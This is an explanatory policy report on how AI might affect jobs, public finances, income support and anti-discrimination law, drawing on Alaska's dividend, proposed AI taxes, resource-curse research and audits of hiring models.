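Alaska, which has paid its residents a dividend since 1982, provides the best evidence on universal, lasting payments. Voters amended the state constitution in 1976 to put at least a quarter of the state's mineral royalties, mostly from oil, into the Alaska Permanent Fund. The fund invests the money around the world and now holds more than $89 billion, or about $120,000 per resident.

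In a 2022 paper, Damon Jones and Marinescu compared employment in Alaska with a weighted combination of other states where employment had followed the same path before 1982. They found no effect on total employment, but the share of people working part time rose by 1.8 percentage points. They suggest that some people worked less while others found jobs because residents spent the dividend locally. A small trial wouldn't show this effect of local spending.

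Matthew Berman and Random Reamey estimated in 2016 that the dividend lifted 15,000 to 25,000 Alaskans out of poverty each year. But paying it as one annual lump sum may do some harm. Brett Watson and colleagues found that police in Anchorage recorded 10% more substance-abuse incidents in the four weeks after the payment, though also 8% fewer property crimes. The dividend has usually been between $1,000 and $2,000 a year, which is too little to live on, so researchers can't use Alaska to learn how many people would stop working if they could live on the payment.

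For a long time the dividend was too popular for politicians to cut. In a 1999 advisory vote, 83% of voters opposed using some of the fund's earnings to pay for government. But when oil revenue collapsed, Governor Bill Walker cut the 2016 dividend by about half, to $1,022. The state's supreme court ruled the next year that, despite the formula in state law, the dividend could be paid only if the legislature appropriated money for it each year, as with other spending. Since 2018 the legislature has drawn about 5% of the fund's value each year to pay for both public services and dividends. That is roughly $5,000 per resident, but the 2025 dividend was only $1,000. The formula, which is still law, would have paid more than $3,000.

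The fund has therefore held up much better than the dividend. The first dividend was also $1,000, but in 1982 that bought more than three times as much. The constitution protects the fund's principal, while legislators weigh the dividend against schools and roads in every budget. Anyone designing a national fund could give the dividend similar legal protection, though that would leave less money for services in a crisis.

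### Could a government afford it?

The effect of AI on public finances depends on how much the economy grows as well as how far the labour share falls. Suppose a country has a total income of 100 units and taxes labour income at 30% and capital income at 15%:

revenue = 0.30 × labour income + 0.15 × capital income

| Economy | Labour income | Capital income | Revenue | Revenue as share of income |
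|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labour share of 60% | 60 | 40 | 24 | 24% |
| Labour share of 30%, no growth | 30 | 70 | 19.5 | 19.5% |
| Labour share of 30%, income doubles | 60 | 140 | 39 | 19.5% |
| Labour share of 10%, income doubles | 20 | 180 | 33 | 16.5% |

With a labour share of 30%, tax revenue falls if the economy doesn't grow but rises by more than half if income doubles. Income has to grow by 23% to keep revenue at 24 units. In the extreme case of Anthropic's economic model, output is 32.4% higher and the labour share is 45.2%, so these tax rates would raise about 28.8 units.

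Tax revenue might rise and still not be enough to replace lost wages. In the last row, workers lose 40 units of income while the government gains only 9. The government would need 64 units to replace all the lost pay and keep existing services. A 32% tax on capital would raise that much, and the tax rate on labour in this example is already close to 32%. The difficulty would be collecting the money from owners, who could move it, hide it or lobby against the tax.

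Public services would also need more money. *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (Bastani, Graetz and colleagues, 2026) uses a model calibrated to the European Union, where governments tax labour more heavily than capital and pay for most health care and education. In the main scenario, machines take over an extra 5% of tasks in the private sector and 2.5% in public services. Output grows by 12%, but the government deficit rises by almost 1% of output if public services expand in line with what people want. If governments freeze the amount of services instead, the deficit falls by 1.5% of output.

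These estimates leave out any rise in unemployment. Bastani and his co-authors also found that governments could offset the extra pressure by linking benefits to prices or wages, which grow more slowly than the economy in their model. But benefits linked only to prices would leave recipients further behind everyone else each year. If those benefits were most people's main income, this would be a severe form of policy drift.

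### What to tax instead of wages

Raising the tax on wages can't make up for a collapse in the labour share. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, calculate the most that a labour tax could raise as a share of output. If *s* is the labour share and *ε* measures how strongly people's working hours respond to their pay after tax, the maximum is

s ÷ (1 + εs)

If *ε* is 0.5, the maximum is about 46% of output when the labour share is 60%, 26% when it is 30%, and less than 10% when it is 10%.

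As long as people still consume most of what the economy produces, Korinek and Lockwood would mainly tax consumption. A 25% consumption tax takes $20 out of every $100 that a worker earns and spends, just as a 20% income tax would. But the consumption tax also falls on people who live off existing wealth, and it doesn't penalise saving. They roughly estimate that replacing all American taxes with a consumption tax would require a rate of about 37.5%.

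The main objection to a consumption tax is that rich people spend a smaller share of their income, so the tax takes a larger share of everyone else's. Equal payments to everyone, funded by the tax, could more than compensate people on low incomes. Owners who reinvested nearly all their profits would still pay very little tax for a long time.

Korinek and Lockwood therefore also recommend taxing economic rents, which are returns above what an investor needs to go ahead. If a company would build a data centre for an 8% return and earns 30%, the government could tax much of the difference without stopping the project. However, rents are hard to recognise. A 30% return may look excessive afterwards, but investors may have needed the chance of earning it to accept a large risk of losing everything.

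The economists would tax AI services that consumers buy and exempt those that businesses use in production, since taxing business use would discourage productive investment. Several American politicians want almost the opposite. A spokesperson for Tom Steyer's campaign for governor of California told Bloomberg Tax (*Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive*) that Steyer's proposed tax would apply to large-scale corporate use and not to consumers.

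One argument for taxing corporate use of AI is that firms don't bear all the losses their layoffs cause. When a firm replaces its staff with AI, those workers lose their pay and spend less at other businesses. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) cites work by Falk and Tsoukalas that would justify an automation tax on those grounds. Such a tax makes sense as a way to slow layoffs, but taxing business use is still an expensive way to raise money.

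In a more distant scenario, AI systems would own most capital and reinvest what they produced, so taxes on wages and human consumption would miss most of the economy. Korinek and Lockwood would tax the AI systems' capital directly. In their simplest model, the best rate equals the rate at which people discount the future, about 4% a year. Under other plausible assumptions it is about 11%, so the exact figure isn't a guide to policy.

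Some of the preparation has to start well before the revenue is needed. The United States is the only member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, without a national value-added tax, the usual way to tax consumption. Korinek and Lockwood also want governments to acquire stakes in AI companies early, as insurance against uncertainty about who will gain. In *Discussion of Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood*, a comment on their paper, Weinzierl (2025) points out that governments also introduced major new taxes in response to earlier economic changes, but sometimes late.

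### Countries without large AI firms

A country can lose wages to AI without gaining much capital income to tax. If a firm in Portugal replaces its accountants with an American AI service, some of the money that paid Portuguese wages goes to an American company. Bastani and his co-authors found that when foreigners own the additional capital, automation worsens public finances even if the government freezes public services. Profits paid abroad escape the country's consumption tax, and may escape its capital tax too.

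Taxing AI where customers use it would help. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) models a British levy on digital services and notes that an American tax on tokens would miss the value consumed in Britain. The paper also tests the common claim that an AI tax would destroy its own base, and finds that revenue is 5–25% lower when AI companies respond to the levy by supplying less than when they do not. That loss is tolerable, but the fall in output to about 78% of its untaxed level is more serious.

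Real taxes of this kind have been much smaller. Britain's digital services tax takes 2% of the revenue that large search engines, social media platforms and online marketplaces earn from British users, and raises about £800 million a year, or roughly £12 per resident. Canada abandoned a similar tax in June 2025 after President Trump broke off trade talks over it. Small countries may therefore need to act together, or rely on ordinary value-added taxes that don't single out American companies.

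An international wealth fund could in principle share the gains more widely. Growiec and his co-authors cite research suggesting that coordination between countries would make basic income and basic capital more effective, because owners would have fewer places to move their money. No such agreement is close, and the countries with the most valuable AI firms have the least reason to sign one.

### Proposals to make AI companies pay

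A tax on profits would currently raise little from the companies that build the leading models. Ramzanali (2026) explains in *34 Ways to Tax AI* that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI pay no federal corporate income tax because they aren't profitable. Their suppliers and larger competitors are profitable, and five of them, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia, together received $75 billion in federal tax breaks in 2025. Ending all of those breaks would raise enough to pay each American adult about $280 a year, if the companies didn't change their behaviour.

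Members of Congress have proposed several other ways to raise the money:

| Proposal | What the government would collect | What it would pay for |
|---|---|---|
| Senator Mark Kelly | Taxes on digital advertising, AI use and AI firms' excess profits | Higher unemployment benefits, training, paid service jobs |
| Representative Greg Casar | A tax on tokens | Jobs in construction, infrastructure, child care and elder care |
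| Senator Bernie Sanders | Half the shares of large AI companies | Equal dividends, health care, education, housing |
| Senator Ron Wyden | A tax on data centres and an end to one of their tax breaks | Help for affected workers and communities |

Kelly's *Make AI Work for Americans Act* would create an AI Horizon Fund with $30 billion from the Treasury, which the new taxes would gradually repay. According to Roll Call's *Tech taxes would drive Kelly’s labor-focused ‘AI Horizon Fund’* (2026), the bill would raise unemployment benefits to at least 75% of past wages for 26 weeks. Over that period, someone who earned $1,000 a week would receive at least $19,500, compared with $13,000 in a typical state today. The higher benefit would help a worker who finds another job within a year, but it would replace less than 4% of the pay lost over ten years without work. The bill therefore mainly addresses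 a temporary shock.

Senator Mark Kelly's *Leaders and Stakeholders Support for the Make AI Work for Americans Act* (2026) lists the president of the Teamsters union and Erika McEntarfer, the dismissed head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics, among the bill's supporters. The bill had no co-sponsors when Kelly introduced it in September. Benefits paid from a dedicated fund could last longer than benefits that depend on Congress approving money every year, but the fund's revenue is uncertain. If competition eventually drove down the price of AI, there might be few excess profits to tax.

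The tax on AI use is also based on the amount of data processed, which has little to do with how much human work the AI replaces. Leahey (2026) points out that the bill defines a unit of processing as 10 kilobytes of data, or about 1,700 words of plain text. A one-megabyte image would therefore be taxed the same as about 170,000 words.

Casar's tax on tokens would be easier to administer, because AI companies already count tokens to bill their customers. Casar argues in The American Prospect that the tax should slow job losses and pay for new jobs. *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026) lists house-building and care for children and older people among the work the tax would fund. Casar's two aims partly conflict, because a tax high enough to stop companies replacing workers would leave few tokens to tax. The price of tokens has also fallen quickly, so a fixed charge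 per token could soon be trivial or prohibitive.

Sanders's bill comes closest to the universal capital that Growiec and his co-authors favour. AI companies with more than $200 million in annual sales would have to give half their shares to a public fund, which would pay out 5% of its average value each year. Sanders estimates that the fund would start at $7 trillion, so it would pay out $350 billion a year, or about $1,000 per American, the same as Alaska's 2025 dividend. Half of the AI industry at 2026 valuations couldn't provide a living income, but the dividend would grow if AI companies took over more of the economy, which is when people would need it most.

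Reason (2026), a libertarian magazine, objects that the companies would be worth less once investors expected the government to take half. This is a serious problem for the $7 trillion estimate. A company that feared a second seizure might also invest less or move abroad. The fund would also give the government voting shares, so the same officials could both regulate AI companies and profit from them. According to Mollenkamp's *Sovereign Wealth Fund Tax on AI Companies Unveiled by Sanders*, the bill appears unlikely to pass a Republican Congress, although the general idea of sharing AI profits has supporters in both parties and in the industry.

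Taxes on data centres would raise much less. Lautz, DiSalvo and Watson of the Tax Foundation estimate in *New Congressional Data Center Tax Proposals Threaten US AI Investment* that Senator Mark Warner's proposal to end faster tax write-offs for AI data centres would raise $29.9 billion over ten years. That is about $11 per adult per year. The money could instead fund the 26-week jobseeker's allowance for about 460,000 people a year, which would be useful in a normal labour market. A basic income would need broad taxes on consumption or capital.

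## Would governments keep supporting people whose work they no longer need?

A government that could afford to support everyone would still have to choose to do so, year after year. Governments today have a practical reason to keep their people healthy, educated and fairly content, because they need them to work, pay taxes and serve in the army. If AI took over most of those roles, even well-funded support programmes might lose much of their political protection.

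Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, develop this worry by comparing AI to oil. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, reach a similar conclusion by looking at how economies, cultures and states depend on human participation. The argument they share has four steps:

1. Governments look after people partly because they depend on them for work, taxes, military service and everyday cooperation.
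2. AI could do most of the work, generate most of the taxable income and take over much of what soldiers and police officers do.
3. A government that depends less on its people has less to lose by neglecting them.
4. The pressure to maintain income support would therefore weaken, even if the laws stayed the same.

Some historical evidence supports the first step. Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage found that countries with mass armies in the First World War increased taxes on the rich far more than countries without them. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, argues that industrial countries built welfare states to prevent socialist revolution, and that elites who no longer needed workers would have an incentive to dismantle them. But dependence is only part of the explanation. Drago and Laine also credit the Enlightenment and the growth of wealth, neither of which AI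 would necessarily reverse.

The second step is true only in some scenarios. If unemployment stayed at 10% for a decade, governments would still need the other 90% of workers. Even in the extreme case of Anthropic's model, workers earn 45% of national income. The argument mainly concerns an economy that needs little human work, and Carvalho presents the worst version of it as unlikely but catastrophic.

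The army and police may matter as much as the economy. Governments have always needed people to enforce their orders, and those people can refuse. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI surveillance and autonomous weapons to weaken this limit on government power, and to make protests easier to predict and stop.

### Who would lose power?

Drago and Laine mostly expect a small group to gain power at everyone else's expense. The people in charge would still get what they wanted, but companies and governments would earn their money from AI, so they would invest in data centres and robots instead of schools and wages.

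Kulveit and his co-authors think even those people could lose control. A company that insists on human decisions may lose business to one that leaves them to AI, and governments face similar pressure from rival countries. Companies that profit from replacing people can spend those profits lobbying for rules that let them replace more. This could happen without anyone planning it, even if each AI system does exactly what its owner asked.

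*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a critique of the paper, finds the first outcome much more plausible. If human work lost its value, people who owned capital would still receive income from it, and governments could tax anything that AI systems earned. The leaders of a few countries and companies would also have strong reasons to cooperate before they all lost control. The critique gives a rough personal estimate that everyone losing power, despite AI that works as intended, is about ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. The reasoning behind this estimate seems sound. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that gradual scenarios also assume AI progress will continue without interruption while people lose influence. A strong enough political backlash could interrupt it.

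Someone living on a public payment could lose it in either scenario, but the two accounts differ on redistribution. Drago and Laine recommend that governments prepare to share the gains, for example through a public wealth fund. Kulveit and his co-authors warn that this only shifts the problem to the relationship between citizens and their government. Paying taxes gives citizens some leverage over their government, but that leverage reverses when the government provides nearly everyone's income.

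### What happened in countries with oil

Some governments already get much of their money without relying on their citizens' work. Political scientists call them rentier states, and use the term "resource curse" for the tendency of resource-rich countries to grow more slowly and have worse government than expected. According to Drago and Laine, oil provides about 75% of government revenue in Saudi Arabia and 30% in Norway, while mining provides about a third in the Democratic Republic of Congo.

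Norway and Congo therefore depend on natural resources to a similar extent, with opposite results. Norway invests its oil money in a fund that was worth more than $300,000 per resident in 2025. In Congo, nearly three-quarters of the population lived on less than $2.15 a day in 2024. Norway had been a stable democracy for more than 60 years before it found oil, with honest officials, working courts and a critical press. Congo has had decades of war and authoritarian rule.

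Norway is an encouraging but incomplete test, because its government still needs its citizens' work. Most Norwegian adults have jobs, and the state taxes wages and spending heavily. The Gulf monarchies are a closer comparison. In Kuwait and Qatar, migrants do most of the private-sector work, much as AI might, and citizens pay no income tax. Both governments still provide citizens with generous benefits and public jobs, but give them little say in how the country is run.

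Dictatorships with similar resources can also treat their people very differently. Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog compared Oman with Equatorial Guinea. Each received slightly more than $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and one man had ruled each country since the 1970s. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, they fell only from 263 to 109, and a small circle around the president kept most of the money.

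Eibl and Hertog think the difference was the threat of revolt. Oman's sultan took power in 1970 during a communist-backed rebellion, so he had good reason to win people over. If that explanation is right, AI could remove the pressure that made Oman's sultan generous, because a ruler with automated security forces would have less to fear from a rebellion. Drago and Laine therefore think democracy is probably necessary to avoid the curse.

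### Does oil actually weaken democracy?

In 2001 the political scientist Michael Ross compared 113 countries and found that those exporting more oil tended to be less democratic. He suggested that oil lets governments keep taxes low, buy support and pay for repression. But a comparison like this can mislead, because bad government may be the reason a country depends on oil. Suppose two countries each export $10 billion of oil a year. Those exports equal 5% of output in a country with a $200 billion economy, but half of output in one whose economy is only $20 billion because corruption has ruined its other industries. The Carnegie Endowment (2017) lists Australia, Canada and the United States among the countries that are rich in resources but don't depend on them.

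Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo tried to avoid this problem by following countries over time, in some cases back to 1800. In 2011 they reported that countries did not generally become less democratic as their resource income grew. Jørgen Juel Andersen and Ross replied that the period was too long, because foreign companies kept much of the profit from oil in developing countries until the 1970s. Andersen and Ross found that once governments took over the industry, oil did make dictatorships less likely to become democracies.

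Studies of new oil discoveries are more convincing, because geology and luck largely determine where the oil is. Kevin Tsui estimated in 2011 that finding 100 billion barrels, roughly what Iraq started with, leaves a country's democracy score almost 20 percentage points below its previous trend after three decades. Tania Masi and Roberto Ricciuti found in 2019 that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but countries that were already fairly democratic did not.

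Oil therefore probably helps dictators stay in power more than it destroys working democracies, which is mildly reassuring for the United States and Europe. But the comparison with AI is imperfect in both directions. Oil has never replaced soldiers, officials and most workers, and it eventually runs out. On the other hand, governments usually own the oil under their territory, whereas private companies own most AI. Democratic governments would have to tax those companies, which might use their wealth to resist.

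### Why governments might keep paying

Pensioners are the most obvious counterexample to the idea that governments support only people whose work they need. Most pensioners don't work and few serve in the army, yet they receive some of the most secure benefits in rich countries. They also vote at high rates: in the 2024 American election, about three-quarters of citizens aged 65 or over voted, compared with fewer than half of those under 25.

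Pensioners have other advantages that a jobless 30-year-old wouldn't share. They have paid contributions for decades, and younger voters expect to become pensioners themselves. But if work became scarce for everyone, people without jobs would be the majority of voters, and pensioners have done well even as a minority.

*How to Count AIs* (2026) makes the more general point that people will still be able to vote and regulate AI after automation. Voting rights don't depend on having a job, although they once did for some people. Britain denied the vote to men who received poor relief until 1918, and hardly any recipients could vote when Parliament cut relief in 1834. Modern recipients are much better placed to defend their benefits, as long as their votes count.

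A richer country could also support people for a smaller share of its output. Paying every American adult $1,000 a month would cost about a tenth of today's national output. If output doubled and the payment only kept up with prices, it would cost a twentieth. The main risk is that AI firms could bid up the price of land and energy, so that recipients needed larger payments to afford housing and heating.

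People sometimes add a weaker reason, which is that companies will always need customers. Suppose companies pay $100 billion in tax, the government gives the money to households, and households spend it all with the same companies. The companies get their money back but have given up $100 billion worth of goods. They would do better to avoid the tax and sell the goods to each other. Drago and Laine think much of the economy could eventually run this way, without ordinary consumers.

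If elections stopped being fair, or courts stopped enforcing the law, voting would no longer protect anyone's income. Pensioners would also lose most of their protection, though perhaps not all. In 2018, for example, Russia's government planned to raise women's pension age by eight years but settled for five after protests. A lower cost would still make support affordable, but it wouldn't give a ruler a reason to provide it. Equatorial Guinea, for example, could have afforded far better health care than it had.

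Company owners also need courts, because shares are worth little if nobody enforces the owner's rights. Many wealthy people would therefore have a reason to defend the rule of law, even if they disliked the taxes it let governments collect. Someone who controlled automated security forces would have much less reason to do so.

### Does job loss increase support for redistribution?

If voting is the main protection, its strength depends on what people vote for when jobs disappear. Yotam Margalit surveyed the same Americans repeatedly between 2007 and 2011 and found that losing a job made people considerably more supportive of welfare spending. The change was larger among Republicans than Democrats. But it faded as people found work again, so a temporary shock might raise support only briefly.

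The threat of automation has had less consistent effects. Stefan Thewissen and David Rueda found that Europeans whose jobs were easier to automate were more likely to favour redistribution. But in a survey experiment by Baobao Zhang, telling Americans about the risk of automation did not change their policy preferences. People may need to lose a job, or see others nearby lose theirs, before they want the government to act.

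People who lose their jobs to AI may also want something other than income support. Massimo Anelli, Italo Colantone and Piero Stanig studied elections in 13 western European countries and found that people more exposed to industrial robots were more likely to vote for the radical right. *What is Work For?* (2026) looks for an explanation in what work provides besides pay. Someone who has lost status and a daily purpose may not feel that a monthly payment makes up for the loss, and may prefer a party that promises to bring the old jobs back. Such voters could support limits on AI or immigration while opposing a basic income.

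Whether high unemployment unites voters also depends on who is at risk. Philipp Rehm, Jacob Hacker and Mark Schlesinger found in 2012 that support for unemployment benefits is broader where the risk of losing a job is not concentrated among the poor. If low-paid workers face nearly all the risk, better-paid workers see little reason to help pay for benefits. AI threatens the jobs of many well-paid office workers, so it could create an unusually broad coalition for benefits. That coalition might break up once it became clear whose jobs were safe, because the long-term unemployed would again be mostly poor.

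*The Politics of Jobless Prosperity*, a May 2026 essay, predicts a serious backlash if unemployment rises by at least two percentage points and voters blame AI. Recent estimates suggest that each additional point of unemployment lowers the vote share of the president's party by about one percentage point. A two-point shift in the vote would have changed the winner in 2024. The backlash could extend well beyond people who lose their jobs, because voters judge the economy partly by what happens to their neighbours and others like them.

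However, these estimates come mainly from recessions, when output falls as well. The essay argues that the New Deal was possible partly because the Depression had hurt the financial elite along with everyone else. In an AI boom, owners would be richer than ever and could spend more on resisting new taxes. Voters might be angrier at being left out of a boom than in a recession, but the essay predicts that much of that anger would lead to demands to ban AI in particular industries and to require workers' consent for automation.

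In a Fox News poll the month before the essay appeared, at most 1% of respondents named AI as the most important problem facing the United States. Surveys also showed that the parties agreed on regulating AI in general but agreed less on specific economic measures, where Democrats favoured more intervention. Neither a mass movement for income support nor organised opposition to one had formed yet.

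### Legal and financial protections

Supporters of a safety net could use the time before a crisis to make it harder to remove. Drago and Laine suggest constitutional requirements that governments meet people's basic needs. Germany already has a similar requirement. In 2010 its constitutional court derived a right to a minimum income from the protection of human dignity, and in 2019 it struck down cuts of more than 30% for claimants who refused to cooperate. Parliament still decides how to calculate the minimum, so a determined government could reduce it gradually.

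American courts give benefits much less protection. The Supreme Court ruled in *Flemming v. Nestor* (1960) that workers have no property right to future Social Security benefits, even after years of contributions, so Congress can cut them by ordinary law. A constitutional amendment would protect them better, but it normally needs two-thirds of both houses of Congress and the approval of 38 states.

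A constitution also protects people only until someone changes it. Hungary's old constitution gave citizens a right to social security. In 2010 the Fidesz party won two-thirds of the seats in parliament, enough to replace the constitution by itself. The new constitution only requires Hungary to "strive to provide" social security, and lets lawmakers tie benefits to how useful a recipient's activity is to the community. That provision would be dangerous if most people's work were no longer needed. In 2011 parliament also cut the maximum duration of unemployment benefits from nine months to three.

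Assets that people own individually depend on independent courts as much as public benefits do, although they may seem safer because taking them feels like theft. In 2010, the Hungarian government told about three million people with private pension accounts to transfer the money to the state or lose their right to build up more state pension. Parliament had just removed most of the constitutional court's power to review budget and tax laws. Nearly all the account holders complied, and the state acquired assets worth roughly $14 billion.

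An independent fund can keep money away from politicians in ordinary years, but they can change the law that created it. In 2000 the World Bank agreed to support an oil pipeline in Chad on condition that the government saved 10% of certain oil revenues for future generations. Chad started exporting oil in 2003, and by early 2006 it had abolished the savings fund and made security a priority for spending. Democracies also override such protections. Ireland created a pension fund in 2001 that the government was not supposed to touch until 2025, but after the financial crisis it used about €20 billion from the fund to rescue banks. Legislators can also leave a fund intact and cut what it pays out, as they have in Alaska.

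Universal eligibility protects a benefit by giving everyone a reason to defend it. In 2024 the British government stopped paying a winter fuel allowance to most pensioners. The decision was so unpopular that the government restored the payment to about nine million of them in 2025. But a government can let even a universal benefit shrink without abolishing it. In 2010 Iran began paying nearly everyone about $45 a month to make up for cuts in fuel subsidies, then left the amount unchanged for years while inflation destroyed most of its value.

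A government that promises support to everyone can also narrow who is included. Kuwait's emir suspended parliament in May 2024, and the government has since revoked the citizenship of tens of thousands of people. It promised that women who had become citizens through marriage would keep some benefits, but they lost their political rights and now depend on the government to keep that promise.

All four protections fail if one party or ruler controls the legislature and the courts. They are useful against more common threats, such as a narrow majority, a budget crisis or a few years of public indifference. Combining them would help, because opponents of a universal dividend paid from a constitutionally protected fund would have to change the constitution and take money from every voter. Individual accounts would add protection only if the courts were more reliable than the legislature.

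None of these measures would make the government need its citizens again. *It's the rents, stupid! The political economy of the resource curse* argues that reforms in resource-rich countries won't work if they ignore the interests that keep bad institutions in place. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) therefore looks for a way to give people economic leverage like workers' power to withhold their labour. For example, each person could control a small share of the country's computing power and rent it to companies. If the government stopped respecting people's rights, they could refuse to rent out their shares, though this would work only if the government couldn't seize the computers.

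Drago and Laine would also try to delay the problem by developing AI that makes workers more productive instead of replacing them. They accept that this won't work forever, but voters would have more time to strengthen courts, election rules and income support while employers and governments still needed their work.

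## Will laws against algorithmic bias last, and will they still work?

Voters and courts would also decide how well the law protects people from unfair automated decisions about jobs, loans and benefits. Automated decisions are already common. Surveys suggest that more than 80% of American employers use AI tools in hiring, according to Insurance Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026). The main American laws against discrimination are decades older than these tools. Since 2025, federal agencies have largely stopped enforcing an important part of those laws, and lawmakers have postponed or replaced some of the newer rules written for AI.

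### How the law detects bias

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers to discriminate by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin, and other statutes cover age and disability. The most obvious violation is intentional discrimination, in which an employer treats someone worse because of one of these traits. Employers can do this with software. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces these laws, accused the tutoring company iTutorGroup of programming its system to reject women aged 55 or over and men aged 60 or over. The company paid $365,000 in 2023 to settle the case.

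Disparate impact is the doctrine that a neutral rule can be unlawful if it disadvantages a protected group without adequate justification, even if nobody intended it to. The Supreme Court established it in *Griggs v. Duke Power* in 1971, and Congress wrote it into Title VII in 1991 (JURIST, *DOJ legal opinion challenges EEOC ‘disparate impact’ policies*, 2026). The law firm Parsons Behle gives an example in *DOJ Issues Opinion Stating EEOC Disparate Impact Guidelines Are Unconstitutional* (2026). A requirement that employees be able to lift 100 pounds would exclude more women than men, so it is lawful only if the business needs it.

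The doctrine matters for AI because a model can pick up a bias that nobody intended. If a company trains a model on its past hiring decisions and its managers used to favour men, the model may learn to score applicants higher for hobbies or phrases that are more common in men's applications.

Investigators usually start by comparing selection rates. Under guidelines that the EEOC and other agencies adopted in 1978, disparate impact is suspected if one group's selection rate is less than four-fifths of the highest group's rate. Suppose a program selects 60 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women for interviews:

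men: 60 ÷ 100 = 60%  
women: 40 ÷ 100 = 40%  
ratio: 40% ÷ 60% ≈ 0.67

The ratio is below 0.8, so the program fails the test. It would have passed if it had selected 48 women.

The four-fifths test is only a rule of thumb. If the program had selected 6 of 10 men and 4 of 10 women, the ratio would be the same, but chance could easily explain the difference. If it had selected 50% of 100,000 men and 49% of 100,000 women, it would pass with a ratio of 0.98, even though a difference that large would be very unlikely to arise by chance. Courts therefore also look at statistical significance.

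An employer whose program fails can dispute the numbers, for example by showing that many of the women lacked a licence the job requires. If the disparity is real, the employer must prove that the procedure is job-related and consistent with business necessity, as National Law Review's *The EEOC’s Regulatory Agenda* (2026) explains. A study showing that high scorers later did the job better would help. The applicants can still win if the employer refuses to use another method that would serve it equally well with a smaller disparity.

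### Why fairness measures conflict

Equal selection rates are one reasonable standard of fairness. Another is that suitable applicants have the same chance of selection whatever their group, and a third is that a recommendation is equally reliable for every group. A program usually can't meet all three if the groups' base rates differ, meaning that a larger share of one group is suitable for the job.

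Suppose 50 of 100 applicants in group A are suitable and 20 of 100 in group B. The program selects 80% of suitable applicants and 20% of unsuitable ones in both groups.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Suitable applicants selected | 40 of 50 | 16 of 20 |
| Unsuitable applicants selected | 10 of 50 | 16 of 80 |
| Total selected | 50 | 32 |
| Share of those selected who are suitable | 80% | 50% |

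The program makes mistakes at the same rate in both groups, but it fails the four-fifths test with a ratio of 0.64. Its recommendations are also much less reliable for group B. To make them equally reliable while still selecting 16 suitable people from group B, the program could select only 4 unsuitable ones. An unsuitable applicant would then have a 20% chance of selection in group A and a 5% chance in group B. To equalise selection rates by choosing 50 people from each group, the program would have to select at least 30 unsuitable people from group B.

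In 2016 Jon Kleinberg and colleagues, and separately Alexandra Chouldechova, proved that this kind of conflict is unavoidable unless base rates are equal or predictions are perfect. Even perfect predictions wouldn't equalise selection rates in this example, because the program would select 50 people from group A and 20 from group B.

American law starts with selection rates and lets the employer justify a gap between groups. This compromise is reasonable, but it depends on good evidence of who is suitable. If a company judges suitability by its managers' past ratings and those managers underrated women, the difference between the shares of men and women judged suitable may be a product of bias.

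### What audits of language models have found

Researchers audit hiring models by sending them the same application under different names. In 2024 Kyra Wilson and Aylin Caliskan tested three language models that score how well a résumé matches a job description, using more than 500 of each. The models significantly favoured names associated with white people in 85% of tests and names associated with Black people in 9%. They favoured women's names over men's in only 11%.

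Other models have different biases. In a 2025 study, Jiafu An and colleagues had five widely used chatbots score about 361,000 made-up résumés with randomly assigned names and qualifications. Among otherwise similar candidates, the models scored women higher than men and Black men lower than white men. The differences would change a candidate's chance of being hired by about one to three percentage points. Differences that small would easily pass the four-fifths test in most cases, but they could affect many people if a large share of employers used the same model.

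The result can also depend on how the test is set up. Adam Karvonen and Samuel Marks found in 2025 that telling models not to discriminate worked in simple tests. When they added realistic details, such as a company's name and a description of its culture, the models favoured Black over white candidates and women over men, with interview rates differing by up to 12%.

Employers in late 2026 mostly have newer models, so these numbers are poor estimates of current bias. But they make it hard to trust a developer's claim that its tests found a model fair, because the model may behave differently in an employer's own system.

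Averages can also hide bias. *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice* (Sellers, 2026) cites Stanford research in which a hiring tool could pass an overall audit while systematically screening out Black applicants. For example, a tool might select 60 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women for engineering jobs, and the reverse for office jobs. The ratio of the lower selection rate to the higher would be 1 overall but 0.5 for each type of job.

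### Federal enforcement since April 2025

In April 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to stop using disparate-impact liability wherever possible. The order describes the doctrine as a threat to equal treatment, because employers who fear statistical disparities may make decisions based on race to avoid them.

The agencies have largely complied. The EEOC stopped investigating complaints based only on disparate impact, over the objection of its one Democratic commissioner, Kalpana Kotagal. She pointed to the growing use of AI tools that can contain biases, according to Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact*. In April 2026 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau removed disparate impact from its rules on credit, although the Fair Housing Act and many state laws still impose such liability, as Mondaq's *Regulation B Rulemaking Finalized* notes. The Federal Trade Commission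 gave up these claims in August.

The Justice Department went further in June. The DOJ Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) concludes that the EEOC's guidelines are unconstitutional and that disparate impact covers only practices that reflect a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination. On this reading, an employer only has to show that a practice rationally serves a valid business purpose. Almost any AI score would probably pass that test, because a company can nearly always say it wanted to find good workers quickly.

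Neither the order nor the opinion changed Title VII. Courts don't have to follow the opinion, and private plaintiffs can still bring disparate-impact claims unless judges decide otherwise, as Arnall Golden Gregory's *DOJ Concludes Title VII Disparate Impact Liability Is Unconstitutional* points out. States can also enforce their own laws.

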